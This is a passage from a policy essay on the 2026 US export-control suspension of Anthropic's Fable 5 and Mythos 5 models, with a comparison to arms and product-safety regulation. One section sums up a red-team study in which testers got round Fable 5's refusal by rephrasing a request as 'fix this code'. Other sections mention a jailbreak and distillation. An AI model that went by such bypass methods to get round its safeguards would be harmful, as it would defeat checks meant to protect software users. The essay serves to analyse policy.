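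The text still dealt with military users, since Commerce wanted to keep the chips from them. But Amodei's comparison had no visible effect on the decision, and nobody would take a commission on selling nuclear weapons to a hostile state. The sale looks a little more like the trade in conventional arms, in which governments often export older or weaker equipment and keep the best for themselves, although they don't usually export it to their main rival. Supporters argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and that American firms should have the revenue, and these strategic and commercial interests explain the decision without the weapons comparison.

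### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with filters meant to block hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Then somebody reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round the filters. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), citing anonymous sources in the administration, reports that senior officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei had several tense calls with officials, including the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The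 letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, or face criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

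Journalists who saw the letter described its reasons differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, in a story carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about such users. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence that these models posed it. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked him for that evidence in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard.

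### Can using a model be an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, but he applied it to every foreigner. He also cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

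Neither law treats the model as a munition. The Commerce Department didn't classify Fable 5. Using a control list entry for model weights would have been simpler, but the administration had dropped the only one in May 2025.

It was unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting, since a customer sends a question to the company's servers and gets an answer back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

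| What the export might be | Whom a control would reach | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, but no ordinary customer | Good |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Customers who ask for them | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign customer | Doubtful, because the rules have not usually covered remote use of American software |

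Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves, so it depended on the third reading. Harvard Law Review describes this reading as a considerable stretch. A company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it releases the technology to him, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

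The export rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the ban on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a programmer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why a model's answers should count as a release because foreigners can use them to copy its abilities. Commerce might have made that argument by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing this. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the model and its answers were protected information.

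The weapons comparison can't explain why the order covered only foreigners. A jailbroken model is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it, so officials reasoning from the comparison would have wanted to restrict everybody. They restricted foreigners because a president has broad power over exports but no clear power to order an American company to stop serving Americans. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so the order led to a general shutdown that the law didn't provide for.

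### Weapon or faulty product

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side the next day. He said, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

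That last remark is a demand for consistency, like the one Thompson made about nuclear weapons in the Pentagon dispute. It is only partly fair. Days earlier, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model outside testers found unacceptably risky, but he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions.

In the rest of his complaint, Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. That accusation has little to do with arms dealing, since people say the same about a carmaker that keeps selling a car it knows has faulty brakes. It would make sense without the word "cyberweapon", which made the fault sound worse.

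Whether there was a serious fault depends on what the jailbreak did. Anthropic said the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without any bypass. The company admitted that it could not make any model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch people who used them.

The security researcher Katie Moussouris described the testers' paper on the website of her company, Luta Security. The testers gave three Anthropic models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked them to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The testers then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris thought that removing this ability would make the model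 worse for defenders. In the 1990s, opponents of the encryption rules had printed code on T-shirts labelled as munitions, and she felt like making a new one that said "fix this code".

Researchers had made much the same complaint about the 2013 intrusion software entry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which Moussouris's account doesn't rule out. If it had, the danger was theft or distillation, and a harmless demonstration of the jailbreak would be irrelevant. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their discussions of the jailbreak.

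The export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out a respectable general argument for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls, the argument goes, have always covered software and intangible technology, and a leading AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist for. This argument treats the model less like a bomb than like a machine tool or a laser, which a company may usually sell after somebody has checked the buyer.

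### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Export officials use "diversion" to mean goods ending up with someone other than the approved buyer. This part of the episode borrowed most from the arms trade, and the comparison fitted quite well because Anthropic could see who its customers were and cut them off.

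Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Ratcliffe also made his remark about digital nuclear weapons on June 30, so the best-known comparison of the episode can't have caused the restrictions.

Other officials may have made similar comparisons in private before June 12. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee only that the decision followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Nobody outside the government can check that evaluation, so there isn't enough evidence to say that the weapons comparison influenced anyone.

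Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Sacks denied any link with the earlier dispute. The best evidence for his denial is that two weeks later, officials also asked a company they were on good terms with to hold back a model.

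### GPT-5.6 and a voluntary scheme

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it started instead with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The Al Habtoor Research Centre quotes him as writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." In early July the administration approved a broad release.

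Officials had no published rule to apply. On June 2 Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Officials and companies would also choose "trusted partners" to get the models early. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

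The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that Trump created a licensing system in practice. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. Kessler more or less confirmed this in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order. The think tank regularly opposes Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and court review.

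Some of the scheme looks like ordinary caution about software flaws, since giving defenders early access has the same purpose as reporting a flaw privately. Anthropic had given defenders early access to Mythos Preview without a government order. On this reading, Trump's officials adopted a practice from computer security, and the weapons comparison added urgency at most.

Outsiders cannot check whether the scheme uses weapons categories, because officials finished it in August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could see it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The arms rules of the 1990s were more open in this respect, since Karn could look up the Munitions List category that covered his disk.

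Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. Heath (2026) makes a related criticism in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. By the end of June, some people in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

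### Kimi K3 and the models that come in

In July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, Americans argued about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. Non-proliferation is a poor guide to that question, because the developer and anyone abroad who has downloaded the model already have it. An American ban would take it away only from Americans who obey the law, including those who use it to repair software.

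A ban could still make sense for other reasons. Officials might fear that a Chinese developer had hidden something harmful in the model, or that American companies would come to depend on a rival's technology. The United States gave these reasons for keeping Huawei equipment out of its telephone networks. In this respect the model is more like a suspect component than a weapon, and the same concerns would apply to a Chinese model that was bad at hacking.

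Export controls cover what leaves the United States, not foreign model weights coming in. Harvard Law Review mentions an emergency order, designed for imports, on foreign threats to American information technology. But the law authorizing that order bars controls on "informational materials", which might include model weights. Americans also have some right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

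In late September lawyers were still working out what the government could do about open weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the government little room to act. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points. For an American model, one such point is the developer's decision to publish. For a Chinese model, the nearest equivalent is the supply of chips, and the H200 decision had loosened controls on that supply.

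The comparison of software to speech has returned with these questions. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who had defended Anthropic against the Pentagon, wants lawyers to look for cases showing that making, sharing and using advanced AI is protected expression. He thinks they need something better than "'code is speech' copium". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is a sensible way around the dispute, because the safeguards Judge Fletcher demanded in Bernstein's case, such as a firm deadline and prompt review by a court, would be useful to a company whether its model is more like speech or a weapon.

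### Product safety as the alternative

Anthropic used the vocabulary of cars and toys when it objected to the government "recalling" its model. That August, Sacks mocked a similar idea as a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), who reports the insult in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The insult is much milder than the ones about arms dealers, because people think of the DMV as slow but don't think worse of anyone for having a driving licence.

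The European Union modelled its AI Act, in force since August 2024, on its product-safety laws for goods such as lifts and toys. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must assess the risks, keep records, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it with the CE mark, which also appears on European electrical goods. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

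European lawmakers shared some of Biden's fears. In the AI Act's preamble, they mention help with offensive hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also used the computing power needed to train a model to decide which models to worry about. But they didn't require export licences or call the models dual-use, which is further evidence that lawmakers can fear a model's use in weapons without regulating it as one.

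The Act allows for what happened in June. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the provider. It also has to give reasons for its decision, which the provider can challenge in court. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor proportionate remedies for them.

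Europeans wrote a calmer law because of the EU's legal powers, not because they chose a calmer comparison. The EU's treaties give it wide powers over the single market but leave national security to its member states, so the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU used the product law available to it, as Lutnick did with export law.

The comparison with product safety also fits AI poorly in places. An inspector knows what to test on a lift because it has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands. Safety law also deals mostly with accidents and careless users. A murder committed with a kitchen knife doesn't lead to a recall, because the knife isn't defective, and a model that helps a thief may also be working as its maker intended. Recalls also depend on the maker being able to reach the product. A carmaker can write to the registered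 owner of every faulty car, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has it.
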